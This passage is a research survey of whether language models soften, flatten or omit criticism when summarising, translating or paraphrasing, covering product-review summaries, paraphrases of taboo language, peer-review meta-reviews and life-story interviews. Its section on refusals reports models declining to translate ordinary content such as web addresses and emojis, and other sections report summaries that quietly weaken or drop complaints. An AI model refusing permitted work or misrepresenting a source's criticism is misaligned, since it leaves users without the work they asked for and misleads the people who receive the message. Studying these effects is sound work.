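EC = (1/K) × Σₖ |p − pₖ|

Suppose four positive reviews have an average coverage of 0.5 and four negative ones have an average of 0.3. The overall average is 0.4, and each group's average differs from it by 0.1, so EC is 0.1. An EC of 0 would mean that both groups were covered equally.

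Equal Coverage cannot show whether a system leans the same way every time. Coverage Parity does this by taking the difference between each review's coverage and the average for its own set, then averaging these differences for each group across the whole collection:

CP = (1/K) × Σₖ |average difference for group k|

If half of a system's summaries lean towards praise by 0.1 and half lean towards complaints by the same amount, the average EC is 0.1 but CP is 0. If every summary leans towards praise by 0.1, CP is also 0.1. The formula removes the sign of each group's average difference, but that sign shows which side the summaries favour. A negative value for negative reviews means the summaries under-represent them.

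Li and colleagues found that almost all models over-represented whichever opinion dominated a set of Amazon reviews. To keep this from skewing their results, they sampled equal numbers of sets dominated by each opinion.

An entailment-based measure doesn't detect when a summary makes a complaint milder. "The room was filthy and there was a cockroach in the bed" entails "The room had cleanliness problems", so a summary with the second sentence counts as covering the review. Vagueness can raise the score, because every negative review entails "Some guests had complaints." Li and colleagues found that most models over-represented negative reviews of Amazon products by this measure, but the summaries could still have made each complaint sound milder. That possibility follows from how the measure works, and they did not test it. The calculation also starts from sentences in the summary, so a complaint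 missing from the summary can affect the score only indirectly, by lowering the average for the negative side.

Li and colleagues checked Equal Coverage against human judgement on 25 summaries where it and a measure based on proportions gave different results. Human judgement matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the other measure in 8. Agreement between the three annotators was moderate (Randolph's kappa 0.42). The researchers could not check how accurate the entailment model was on reviews, because they knew of no suitable test set.

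### Politeness after back-translation

An earlier method compared politeness before and after translation. In *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing* (2020), Fu, Fussell and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used Microsoft's software to translate English messages into Chinese and back. They scored the original and the back-translation with the same model, on a scale from −3 (very impolite) to 3, so they didn't have to compare politeness across two languages.

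Fu and colleagues looked at 18 politeness strategies, such as apologies and thanks, and considered a strategy at risk if most messages that used it no longer did when they were returned. Four were at risk: "please", phrases such as "could you", fillers such as "uh", and swearing. On 800 messages that contained one of these, the mean gap between the original and the returned version was 0.43 points. The gap might be smaller for ordinary messages, since they chose these 800 for their at-risk wording.

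The 0.43 is an average of absolute differences, so it combines messages that became ruder with messages that became politer. A translation can make a request blunter by dropping "please" or a complaint milder by dropping "the hell". A study of softening would have to keep the sign of each difference. Translating the message back also adds errors, and the tester cannot tell which of the two translations changed the tone.

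More importantly for criticism, the scoring model considers only the 18 strategies. "The methods section is careless" and "The methods section is careful" would get the same score because neither uses any of these strategies. Fu and colleagues also relied on the model's predictions throughout, without asking people how polite the returned messages sounded.

### Can a model be the judge?

Testers now often ask a language model to match the units and rate their severity, but that model may share the tendency being tested. A model that writes "should be revisited" for "redo" may also rate the two phrases as equally severe, and would then miss the softening. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) drew early attention to score inflation by model evaluators, using summaries of news articles. Zhou and colleagues used separate models for scoring and testing. This guards against self-preference,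 but it doesn't help if most models have learned to soften criticism in the same way.

Judges also respond to changes in wording when the facts stay the same. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), four models rated the severity of Chinese news headlines on a five-point scale. Emotional wording combined with an approximate quantity raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points over an objective version. Showing the models the article as well cut this bias by 54% to 80%. A judge of criticism should likewise see some background, such as the report that the analyst reviewed, but not a copy of the note labelled as the source.

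Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) used a strict judge, told to assume that a summary was flawed, and a lenient one, told to give higher scores if the summary's direction, positive or negative, matched the article's. The summary of the analyst's note would do well with the lenient judge, because it is still a list of things to fix.

Some evidence also favours model judges. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge and ordinary human annotators against an expert auditor's labels for 522 customer-service cases. The model did better than the annotators on almost every metric and worked about 15 times faster. But the questions were whether the summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the agent had promised, and was true. None concerned how angry the customer was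 or how bad the fault was, so the result supports using a model to match units more than to rate severity.

Before trusting any judge, a tester should compare it with people on a sample of the same material. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared several models' rankings of summaries from six systems with those of human raters. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, and the models picked the same winner as most raters in 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs. That agreement may be good enough to rank systems, but a judge could still easily be wrong about any one letter.

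The human raters need checking too, and raw agreement can flatter them. Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 units as present and agree on 90 units. Since both say "present" so often, they would agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree on 90% of items but would agree on 82% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%. Zhou and colleagues' experts reached 0.60 overall when deciding which disputed facts were important, but only 0.45 on customer-service conversations, the kind most likely to contain complaints.

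A statistic for agreement on severity ratings needs to take distance into account, because raters who give 3 and 4 disagree less than raters who give 0 and 4. Krippendorff's alpha can do this, and it works with any number of raters. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which reports an alpha of 0.784 for comparisons of summaries, treats values above 0.667 as substantial agreement and values above 0.800 as strong.

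High agreement between raters shows only that they interpret the text in the same way. Three raters who know office language may all agree that "should be revisited" softens nothing, but a newcomer may read the phrase as milder criticism than was intended. The raters should therefore resemble the people who will receive the relayed message.

Planting changes of known size is a more direct check on both human and model judges. The tester writes each criticism at several strengths, for example "redo the statistics", "the statistics need some work" and "the statistics could be revisited", and checks whether the judge ranks them correctly. The tester also submits unaltered copies of the source as if they were outputs. Any average shift the judge reports on those copies is the judge's own error, and the tester should know the size of that error before interpreting a shift of −0.3 in a real summary.

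## Translation and paraphrase of harsh language

A person who asks a model to translate or paraphrase a text wants all of its content kept, so saving space doesn't justify weakening or omitting a criticism. Researchers have tested both tasks, but mostly with angry, gloomy or obscene language, which overlaps only partly with criticism.

### Press conferences in Chinese and English

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence mirror the human's emotions?*, came closest to testing how machines translate a hard message. They collected Chinese speeches from press conferences and English versions by human interpreters and by machines. To measure emotion, they used two editions of LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that uses word lists to calculate what share of a text's words falls into categories such as positive and negative emotion.

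Overall, the machines conveyed the speakers' feelings about as well as the human interpreters did, but they weakened negative emotion and strengthened positive emotion more than the humans did. This shift toward the positive would soften criticism. It differs from flattening, which would have weakened positive emotion too.

Zhang and colleagues welcome the result as a sign that machine interpreting can align with human values. A reporter trying to judge how angry a ministry is would have less reason to welcome it. Human interpreters also adjust a speaker's tone for their own reasons, so even a machine that matched them exactly might not be faithful to the speaker.

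Counting words has well-known weaknesses. LIWC counts words one at a time, so "we are not happy with this agreement" registers as positive because it contains "happy". If an interpreter turns "we condemn" into "we regret" and both verbs are on the negative list, the count stays the same although the statement is much milder. The count of negative emotion at a press conference also includes expressions of grief over a flood, which are not criticism. The Chinese and English lists contain different words, so part of any difference in scores between a speech and its translation may come from the lists.

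The comparison between human and machine translations is more reliable because both are in English. Wordiness alone can't explain the difference, since padding should reduce the share of positive words as well as negative ones, and the positive share went up. The counts don't show whether the machines weakened particular accusations or only the language around them.

### Offensive sentences in other words

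Paraphrase avoids the problem of comparing two languages. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) took 599 expressions, many of them racist, homophobic, transphobic or misogynistic, from slang dictionaries and similar works, and found 23,347 sentences on the web that contained them. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase each sentence three times, giving it only the instruction "Paraphrase the following sentence".

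Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes, from 1 (formal or polite) to 4 (taboo), without knowing which were which. A negative shift means that the paraphrase was less offensive than the original.

| Class of the original | Level | Paraphrases that stayed in the class | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 1 | 87.1% | +0.16 |
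| Informal | 2 | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory (insulting or demeaning) | 3 | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo (obscene or highly offensive) | 4 | 15.6% | −1.70 |

About half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) came back as merely informal, and 58.9% of the derogatory ones came back as informal or polite.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the model changed nothing, because raters make mistakes. A mistake about a sentence in the top class can only move it down, which looks like softening, and a mistake about one in the bottom class can only move it up, which looks like coarsening. But mistakes alone should move about as many sentences from informal to taboo as from taboo to informal. Ferrara and colleagues tested for that balance and found that the two counts differed significantly (p < 0.0001), so the model was softening the language.

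In one of their examples, the original opens by addressing the reader with a homophobic slur and asks whether a particular sex act carries a risk of HIV. Two of the model's three paraphrases replace the slur with "individual", and the third opens with "Hey there". All three still ask the question, so someone who read only a paraphrase would know what the writer wanted but not how hostile the writer was.

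The analyst's note from the beginning, "The methods section is careless", is hardly derogatory in this sense. It would probably start in one of the two lower classes, where its rating could not drop much, so the scale would not register a change to "would benefit from more detail". The scale also does not separate praise from criticism. "Fucking brilliant" is as obscene as "fucking useless", and if the model turned them into "excellent" and "ineffective", both would show the same drop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o-mini removes abuse without being asked, and weak evidence about what it does to a civil but damning judgement.

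Ferrara and colleagues attribute the effect to alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable answers. They may well be right, but they tested only one model and had no version without that training to compare it with. The task itself may also contribute, because a paraphrase has to use different words, and the usual alternatives to a slur are another slur or a neutral term. People paraphrasing the same sentences might also choose the neutral term, but the experiment included no human paraphrases for comparison.

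The experiment also gives some evidence on whether a model can judge softening. Ferrara and colleagues had six small open models sort the same sentences. Three of them (Phi 3.5 Mini, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5) put the average drop for taboo sentences at between 0.60 and 0.90, at most about half the experts' figure. These models may have rated the paraphrases as not much milder, or they may just have been bad at the task, since even the best of the six agreed with the experts on only 52% of sentences. Either way, a tester who relied on one of those three would have underestimated the change.

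Translation can remove abuse in the same way. Nishimwe and colleagues, whose comparison of translation guidelines is described earlier, also had models translate posts from social media and forums. By default, Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model from 2024, tended to use softer words in place of swear words. One French writer complains of a "réveil casse couille", which the human translator rendered as "a pain in the ass of a wake-up" and Gemma as "a rough awakening". When its instructions included keeping profanity, Gemma wrote "a shitty wake-up".

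COMET, a standard program for scoring translations against a human reference, gave the mild version 72.70 and the crude one 73.02, a difference that Nishimwe and colleagues consider negligible. A developer who checked only this score would have no reason to notice that the swearing was gone.

A second example is an actual threat, an English tweet that warns people not to "fuck with Merica". Gemma's default German was "Störe Amerika nicht", which means "Don't disturb America". Under the instructions it produced "Fick nicht mit Merica", a word-for-word version that isn't how Germans make this threat. The human translator chose "leg dich nicht mit Merica an", the ordinary German idiom for warning somebody off a fight. It contains no swear word but is still more threatening than Gemma's first attempt. For relayed criticism, preserving this force matters more than preserving the swearing, because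 a translation can keep either one without the other.

### Flattened tweets and rewritten essays

People mostly ask models to rephrase less extreme text. Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal studied tweets about climate change and published their results in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025. According to ScienceBlog, rephrasing significantly reduced the tweets' emotional intensity, whichever model did it and however the user worded the request. The comparison used 50,000 tweets from a collection of about 18.9 million. Rephrased Amazon reviews also came out more neutral.

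Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment* describes an earlier paper, apparently by the same team, in which GPT-4 rephrased 50,000 tweets. That paper scored the tweets with VADER, which adds up the emotional values of words from a list, then makes the total more extreme if the text has capital letters or exclamation marks. If a model changes "This plan is a DISASTER!!!" to "This plan is a disaster", the score moves towards neutral although the writer's opinion of the plan is intact. Tweets often use capitals and exclamation marks for emphasis, so removing them probably accounts for some of the flattening. Ha and O'Donoghue, in *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment*, found that VADER agreed poorly with TextBlob, another popular scoring tool, which is a further reason not to rely on the exact size of the shift.

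The direction of the change is clearer. Enthusiastic and angry posts both lost intensity, which is flattening. A hostile tweet still comes out milder, and its target may not care that praise does too. A reader of many rephrased posts could correct for flattening by treating every opinion as stronger than it looks, but someone who receives a single rephrased complaint has no other posts to compare it with.

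*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reported a more one-sided result from a different task on the same subject, in which models replied to climate posts or continued them. When a post was angry, disgusted, fearful or sad, the models tended to answer in a neutral tone and sometimes in a positive one. But the models were writing their own text, so this only hints at how they relay anger.

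*CLEAR*, the study of rewritten arguments, is harder to interpret. Its models were asked to improve student essays and short argumentative texts, which gave them more freedom than a request to paraphrase would. When the main model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, rewrote the texts, 46% became more negative and 27% more positive by at least a fifth of their original score, while 26% changed by less than that. The average score barely moved, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, so the average alone doesn't show that the tone of nearly three texts in four had shifted.

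The shifts were often tiny, though. For a text that starts at 0.13, a fifth is less than 0.03 points. The essays began mildly positive, so a small "more negative" shift usually took them closer to neutral and didn't make them hostile. The same shift would make a harsh letter harsher. Learning what happens to criticism would require looking only at the texts that began negative, but *CLEAR* reports the shifts for all texts together.

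The German texts in *CLEAR* moved strongly towards positive, which is the opposite direction to the English essays and looks more like the press-conference result. They were short arguments that began mostly neutral, with more negative sentiment than positive. A separate classifier scored them and could be responsible for the difference, so the results don't establish that models treat German and English differently.

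*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, however, used some of the same essays and found more emotional wording, both positive and negative, after models edited them. When people revised the essays themselves, the frequency of any kind of emotional word typically changed by less than 5%. Model edits changed it far more, especially without an expert's feedback. Both studies could be right, because they used different models and measures, and an essay that gains both positive and negative words can keep almost the same balance between them. Together, they show that a model's rewriting does not always remove emotion from a text.

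*CLEAR* also found that in the longer English texts, Llama 3.1 merged sentences between three and eight times per text on average and deleted less than one sentence per text. If paraphrases of criticism follow the same pattern, omission should be rare and restructuring common. Merging sentences can still soften criticism. For example, "The introduction is clear. The methods section is careless" might become "Although the methods section is careless, the introduction is clear", which keeps both claims but makes the praise the main point.

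The evidence that models weaken criticism more than praise in these tasks is limited. The press-conference study supports the claim, and *CLEAR*'s German texts offer less reliable support. The tweets show flattening instead, and *CLEAR*'s English essays show it very slightly. GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases can't be classed as either, because Ferrara and colleagues collected no praise to compare with the abuse.

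### Refusals and added commentary

Sometimes a model refuses to translate a text at all. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) documented this in translations by eight general-purpose models for the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. The models departed from the task most often by refusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused mainly over content that might be harmful or under copyright. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large refused more often over web addresses, emojis and code, so a refusal often did not indicate caution about harmful content. GPT-4 almost never refused. Social media posts accounted for 68% of refusals and news for only 3%.

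Language models have also refused to translate some newspaper-style prose. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) tested systems from March 2024 on 997 general-purpose sentences, translating between four Slavic languages and English. Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refused a few sentences that touched on controversial subjects. Google Translate, a dedicated translation service, translated every sentence and scored almost as well as the better of the two models.

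These systems are no longer in use, but the behaviour persists. In tests by Nishimwe and colleagues, published in December 2025, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 3% of requests without special guidelines. With guidelines, the figure reached 8% on two of the four collections and stayed at 4% or less on the others. The researchers think this is probably because every set of guidelines told the model to preserve profanity. The model also failed on some fragments that were too short, such as a lone hashtag, so part of the 3% is unrelated to offensive language.

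Nishimwe and colleagues had the models translate one line at a time, so even a 3% refusal rate could leave gaps in a longer text. If someone translated a 30-line letter this way, and each line had an independent 3% risk of refusal, the chance of at least one gap would be about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). Real refusals aren't independent, however. They should cluster on offensive lines, so a mild letter would probably be translated in full, while an abusive one would lose the lines its author most wanted the reader to see.

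If a model returns an explanation instead of a translation, the reader can see that something is missing. Most of the models that Briakou and colleagues studied returned long explanations when they refused, but Phi-3-Medium and Aya23 sometimes returned an empty output. If software then joins the translated lines back together, the reader cannot tell that a line was left out.

Added commentary is usually less harmful. In 83% of the cases Briakou and colleagues found, the model offered several alternative translations, generally with hints about when each would suit. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this most, mainly when the source was short and lacked context. Offering alternatives can be the most honest way to translate a curt criticism. The German "Das geht so nicht" might mean "this won't do" or just "it doesn't work like that", and a reader who sees both knows that the severity is uncertain.

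Refusing to translate a passage or adding comments can lower a model's translation score considerably. Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for two of eight languages in the full competition, and for six of eight once Briakou and colleagues removed the passages on which any model had refused or commented. Softening lowers scores far less, judging by Gemma's "rough awakening" and its nearly unchanged score. A developer who trains a model to do well on such measures would therefore have good reason to stop it refusing and adding notes, but hardly any reason to stop it softening. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would make the problem harder to see, since readers notice a refusal but seldom notice a mild adjective.

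GPT-4o-mini directly refused to paraphrase in only 232 of 70,041 attempts (0.3%). In the sample that the experts rated, 84% of its paraphrases of taboo sentences were in a milder class than the originals.

All of these models are at least a generation old, and the closest tests from 2026 don't measure whether translation softens harsh language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation systems for 1,600 languages, tested whether they added toxicity to sentences that had none. It concludes that the systems reliably preserve how toxic a text is, but the test can't detect whether they remove insults.

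*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) estimates how far language models, including OpenAI's recent gpt-5.6-luna, push a post for or against a topic when someone asks them to improve it. This measure would catch a model that rewrote opposition to a policy as support, but it could easily miss one that softened "a disgrace" to "open to question".

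## Summaries of critical reviews and feedback

A summary of a hostile review has to leave most of it out, so one missing complaint is little evidence of softening. Researchers have looked for patterns across hundreds of summaries, counting how often the tone changes or how much of the praise and criticism is included. Their results seem to conflict. Some suggest that models tone down praise more than criticism, and others that models give criticism more than its share of the space. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers counted and which reviews they chose.

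### Product reviews that changed tone

Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models from Meta, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The researchers compared the tone of each source with that of its summary, using the GPT-4o-mini labels described earlier.

When GPT-3.5 summarised the product reviews, the sentiment changed from positive to neutral in 7.4% of all summaries, from negative to neutral in 3.9% and from negative to positive in 1.4%. These changes had the same order of frequency in the other three models. Alessa and colleagues took this to suggest that models tend to downplay positive sentiment in product reviews.

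The figures don't support that reading, because they are shares of all 1,000 summaries. Most Amazon reviews are favourable, so there is much more praise to lose. A fairer comparison takes the negative reviews alone and asks how many of them changed class, then does the same for the positive ones:

share of negative reviews that changed = (negative to neutral + negative to positive) / (all negative reviews)

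Alessa and colleagues don't give the number of reviews in each class. If, for illustration, 15% were negative, 75% positive and 10% neutral, GPT-3.5 would have changed the class of 35% of the negative reviews, (3.9 + 1.4)/15, but only 10% of the positive ones, (7.4 + 0.2)/75. The 0.2 is the percentage of summaries that went from positive to negative.

| Model | Summaries that left the negative class (% of all) | Summaries that left the positive class (% of all) | Negative reviews that changed (assumed mix) | Positive reviews that changed (assumed mix) |
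|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.3% | 7.6% | 35% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 7.4% | 28% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.8% | 6.7% | 39% | 9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.1% | 23.0% | 61% | 31% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed mix of reviews, but the direction of the difference is fairly reliable. If a tenth of the reviews were neutral, negative reviews would have to make up about 37% of the sample for GPT-3.5's two rates to be equal. For the other models, the figure is between 26% and 42%.

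Labelling mistakes probably don't explain the pattern either, because they should move about as many reviews into the negative class as out of it. With GPT-3.5, 53 reviews in 1,000 left the negative class and only 7 entered it.

A changed label still doesn't show what happened to the complaints. A two-star review often contains some praise. If a summary gives that praise as much space as the complaints, GPT-4o-mini may label the summary neutral even though every complaint is there at full strength. The summary would have restructured the criticism without softening it. Five-star reviews often contain no complaints that a summary could give more space to, which may be one reason they kept their label more often.

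Between 5.4% and 7.6% of the product summaries also drew more on the start of the source than on the rest, a tendency mentioned earlier. Such summaries may underrepresent criticism when the reviewer opens with compliments, as polite critics often do.

The results for the interviews were different. GPT-3.5 turned 11.2% of them from negative to neutral, but it also turned 8.6% from neutral to negative. For Llama-3-8B, the two figures were nearly equal, at 8.9% and 8.0%. As with the press conferences, a negative tone in an interview need not be criticism, so the product reviews are better evidence of how the models treat criticism. They suggest that these models weakened criticism more often than they weakened praise.

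### Which reviews the summary covers

When a model combines several reviews into one summary, it can also favour one side by choosing whose points to include. Li and colleagues gave thirteen models sets of eight Amazon reviews and asked for 50-word summaries. They used the coverage measures described earlier to check how well each summary represented the positive, neutral and negative reviews.

All thirteen models over-represented negative reviews the most. Eleven under-represented positive reviews the most, and the other two under-represented neutral reviews the most. COOP, an older system built for summarising opinions, favoured positive reviews instead, and its imbalance was more than twice that of any of the thirteen.

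The models leaned slightly towards criticism, scoring between 0.008 and 0.022 on Coverage Parity, where 0 means no consistent lean. Summaries that Li and colleagues deliberately made as lopsided as possible scored 0.141. Summaries they built by picking sentences at random scored 0.008 and also leaned towards negative reviews, so some of the models' lean may come from the reviews or the measure.

These scores come from the balanced collection described earlier, in which each opinion dominated the same number of sets. Li and colleagues also published separate figures for six of the models. All six over-represented negative reviews when those dominated a set. When positive reviews dominated, five slightly over-represented the praise, while GPT-3.5 still over-represented the complaints.

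Most products on Amazon have mostly favourable reviews, so summaries of an ordinary product's reviews would probably lean less towards complaints, and might favour praise instead. Li and colleagues warn shoppers that a summary may give negative reviews too much weight, but this warning applies best to products that most buyers disliked.

Positive reviews usually lost more coverage from being in the minority than negative reviews did. With Gemma 2 27B, for example, coverage of positive reviews fell 0.076 below the average when negative reviews dominated, while coverage of negative reviews fell only 0.005 below it when positive reviews dominated. Llama 2 70B was the exception, as negative reviews lost more coverage in its summaries.

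These results are compatible with those of Alessa and colleagues. A summary can include a complaint but make it milder, as the example of the filthy hotel room showed. Complaints can therefore get more than their share of the 50 words and still be softened.

A follow-up, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025), found the same kind of imbalance in three small models. Their Coverage Parity scores on Amazon reviews ranged from 1.89 to 2.83 (apparently the earlier scale multiplied by 100), and extra training reduced these to between 0.42 and 0.46. The main results give the size of the imbalance but not its direction, so they can't confirm the lean towards criticism.

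Individual summaries improved much less. Equal Coverage, which measures how lopsided each summary is in either direction, fell only from about 8 to between 6.2 and 6.9. The training mostly stopped the summaries from leaning the same way every time. That helps a shop with thousands of product pages, but someone who reads one summary would hardly notice the change.

### Opinions that few people hold

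Because models tend to favour the majority view, they may soften or omit a serious complaint that only one person makes, such as the student's report in the earlier example that the lecturer had missed four classes.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested the treatment of minority views on a larger scale. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 people in the United States wrote their opinions, which eighteen models then summarised in batches of different sizes. The summaries tended to under-represent minority stances, and the order of the opinions in the input also affected the result.

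This conclusion relies on scores from a program, because people could not have rated every summary against every opinion. To train the program, the researchers asked 4,500 other people to write their own view on one of the questions and then rate how well a summary captured it. The program's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of that size is enough to reveal a broad pattern, but not to determine whether a summary treated one person's opinion fairly.

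Another weakness is that the human raters had not contributed to the opinions being summarised, so they could mark a summary down for lacking a view that nobody in the source had expressed. Raters with unusual opinions would do this most often. The program may therefore have been trained on low ratings for some faithful summaries.

A summary that leaves out minority views can hide criticism of something popular, but it can also exaggerate criticism of something unpopular. If most people oppose a policy, for example, the summary may omit the views of its few supporters.

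### Students' comments on their teachers

Feedback on a person's work resembles the analyst's note more than a product review does, because the person being criticised often reads the summary. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Actionable Course Evaluation Student Feedback to Lecturers*, Zhang, Lindsay and colleagues (2024) summarised 742 students' evaluations of 75 computer science courses at Aalborg University in Denmark. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model now of only historical interest. The model first condensed all the comments on a course, then turned the result into advice for the lecturer.

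Three people checked the summaries and found them largely accurate, but some strong words, including "hopeless" and "super helpful", were missing. Courses that had provoked strong feelings got summaries much like those of courses that had provoked mild ones. The researchers point out that the lecturers would not learn how students were really responding to their teaching.

One published summary of feedback for a lecturer reads "some challenges arise from the lecturer's communication style". This could describe one student who found the accent hard to follow at first or thirty students who understood nothing all term, so the lecturer cannot tell whether to speak a little more slowly or rebuild the course.

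The loss of both "hopeless" and "super helpful" looks like flattening, but the instructions probably contributed by asking for feedback that was "factual, actionable, and appropriate to the instructor". The researchers wanted comments on the teaching, not the person, and "hopeless" could easily count as personal. That doesn't explain the loss of "super helpful". The study didn't test instructions without the request for appropriate feedback, so it's unclear how much the model would have flattened the comments anyway.

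The model also summarised disagreement badly. When one student liked online teaching and another disliked it, the model wrote that all students liked it. In larger classes, it often included only one of two conflicting opinions. These errors made students seem to agree more than they did, and could favour either side.

The model tended to invent points when it had very few comments to summarise. Seven courses had only one response each, and their summaries included suggestions and problems that the student had never raised. Most of these additions were harmless, and the researchers traced them mainly to the second step, in which the model had to give advice. Asking for "actionable" points can therefore add criticism that nobody made, as well as soften the criticism that students did make.

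### Life stories with the worst parts missing

Summaries can also omit the most important parts of sources that are not criticism. For *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries.

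Subbiah and colleagues repeatedly noticed that summaries of interviews omitted or glossed over the gravest events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. In another interview, a woman talked in depth about being sexually abused as a child, but the summary didn't mention it. They suggest that safety training may have caused that omission. They also found the summaries' general framing too positive.

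One of their examples compares a human summary of a woman's life with one by Llama-3.1-8B. The human summary mentions her parents' money troubles, her two brothers' severe health problems, and a first job that she turned down because the training overwhelmed her. The model's summary leaves out all of this and says that she "excelled and eventually became a top performer". It is also considerably shorter, which may account for part of the difference, though it does include her plans to take up ballroom dancing.

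The task encouraged positive summaries, because the models were asked to focus on how each person found meaning in life and to list the person's core values. The most common answers included resilience and personal growth. People probably say less about the disasters in a life when asked what gave it meaning than when asked what happened. The psychologists who evaluated the summaries also mistakenly thought that they covered the whole interview, when they covered only one part. Subbiah and colleagues removed the comments affected by this mistake, but the complaint about missing events was still common.

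Some summaries were more negative than what the speaker had said. One man described early success at school and then a slide into addiction linked to his family, but according to the summary, his entire life had revolved around addiction. Another interviewee, who was Black, described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, which the summary described as "hatred for white people".

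The results apply to complaints only by inference, but an invented example illustrates the risk. A man writes to a hospital that his mother lay on a trolley for eleven hours and died the next morning. A model might summarise this as "the family experienced delays and would welcome better communication". A manager sorting a hundred such summaries could then file the letter with minor complaints, such as those about parking.

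### Peer reviews and the decision to accept

At large machine learning conferences, a senior researcher called an area chair reads the reviews of a paper and writes a meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' arguments and recommends whether to accept the paper. Many area chairs now appear to use a language model for this, so how models relay criticism can affect which papers are accepted.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined reviews and meta-reviews from the ICLR conference. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as AI-aided if the estimate exceeded 15%. By this test, up to 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-aided.

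Sharma and colleagues found that papers with AI-aided meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, even after allowing for the reviewers' average score, how much they disagreed and the subject area. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that would mean a rise to about 55%.

Sharma and colleagues say the AI-aided meta-reviews tend to be more positive, but they are referring to the decisions to accept or reject papers and did not measure tone. They doubt that the model caused the difference. Area chairs may use a model mainly when they have already decided to accept a paper, and write rejections themselves because a rejection needs detailed reasons. More lenient area chairs may also be keener on the technology. The detection method could also contribute, because it would flag acceptances more readily if the words it treats as typical of AI are more common in praise than in criticism.

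To see what a model would decide alone, Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to write the meta-reviews. It was much stricter than the area chairs. Among the 108 papers whose real meta-review appeared to be human-written, GPT-4o accepted 17.6% and the area chairs accepted 40.7%. Across all 230 papers, the figures were 19.1% and 46.5%. The area chairs accepted every paper that GPT-4o accepted, so the papers it rejected from their accepted list were mostly the weaker ones.

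GPT-4o was lenient when it wrote its own reviews of papers, which is a reason for caution before concluding that it passes on criticism at full strength or even exaggerates it. It gave almost every paper 6 or 7 out of 10, including papers that people had rated as poor. On ICLR 2025 papers that appeared to be human-written, its scores averaged 1.6 points higher than human reviewers' scores.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both results. The conference's scale labels a score of 8 "accept", although reviewers generally reserve it for very good papers. A model that takes the label literally would give high scores to papers it considers worth accepting. As a meta-reviewer, it would also reject papers whose scores an experienced area chair would consider good enough. If this explanation is right, GPT-4o's strictness reflects how it reads the scale and is weak evidence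 of how it treats the reviewers' criticism.

The decision to accept or reject a paper is also a poor measure of fidelity because it depends on factors outside the reviews, such as how many papers the conference can take and whether the authors have answered the objections. Two area chairs could report the same criticisms equally well and still disagree about whether to accept the paper.

The text of a meta-review can also be unfaithful to the reviews when the decision is right. Suppose a reviewer writes that the proof of the main theorem is wrong. A meta-review could reject the paper, as the reviewer wanted, but say only that "The theoretical section would benefit from further clarification." The authors might then add explanations to the proof instead of correcting it. A meta-review that recommended acceptance on condition that the authors "correct the error in the main proof" would be more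 lenient but more faithful. Sharma and colleagues compared only the decisions, so they could not detect this difference, which requires checking each of the reviewers' criticisms against the text of the meta-review.

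## Messages carried between people by models

An analyst can ask an assistant to "tell him the statistics won't do", and the assistant can turn that into an email to a colleague. The colleague's own assistant can then summarise the email in one line at the top of his inbox. One model has chosen the words and another has judged how strong they are, without the analyst seeing the summary or the colleague seeing the original instruction.

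### From a stance to an argument and back

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". The researchers gave a model a proposition and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. The model wrote an argument of at most 100 words that fitted the stance without naming it. In a separate call, with no access to the first, the same model read the argument and picked the stance it seemed to express. The researchers repeated this 100 times for every stance on every proposition.

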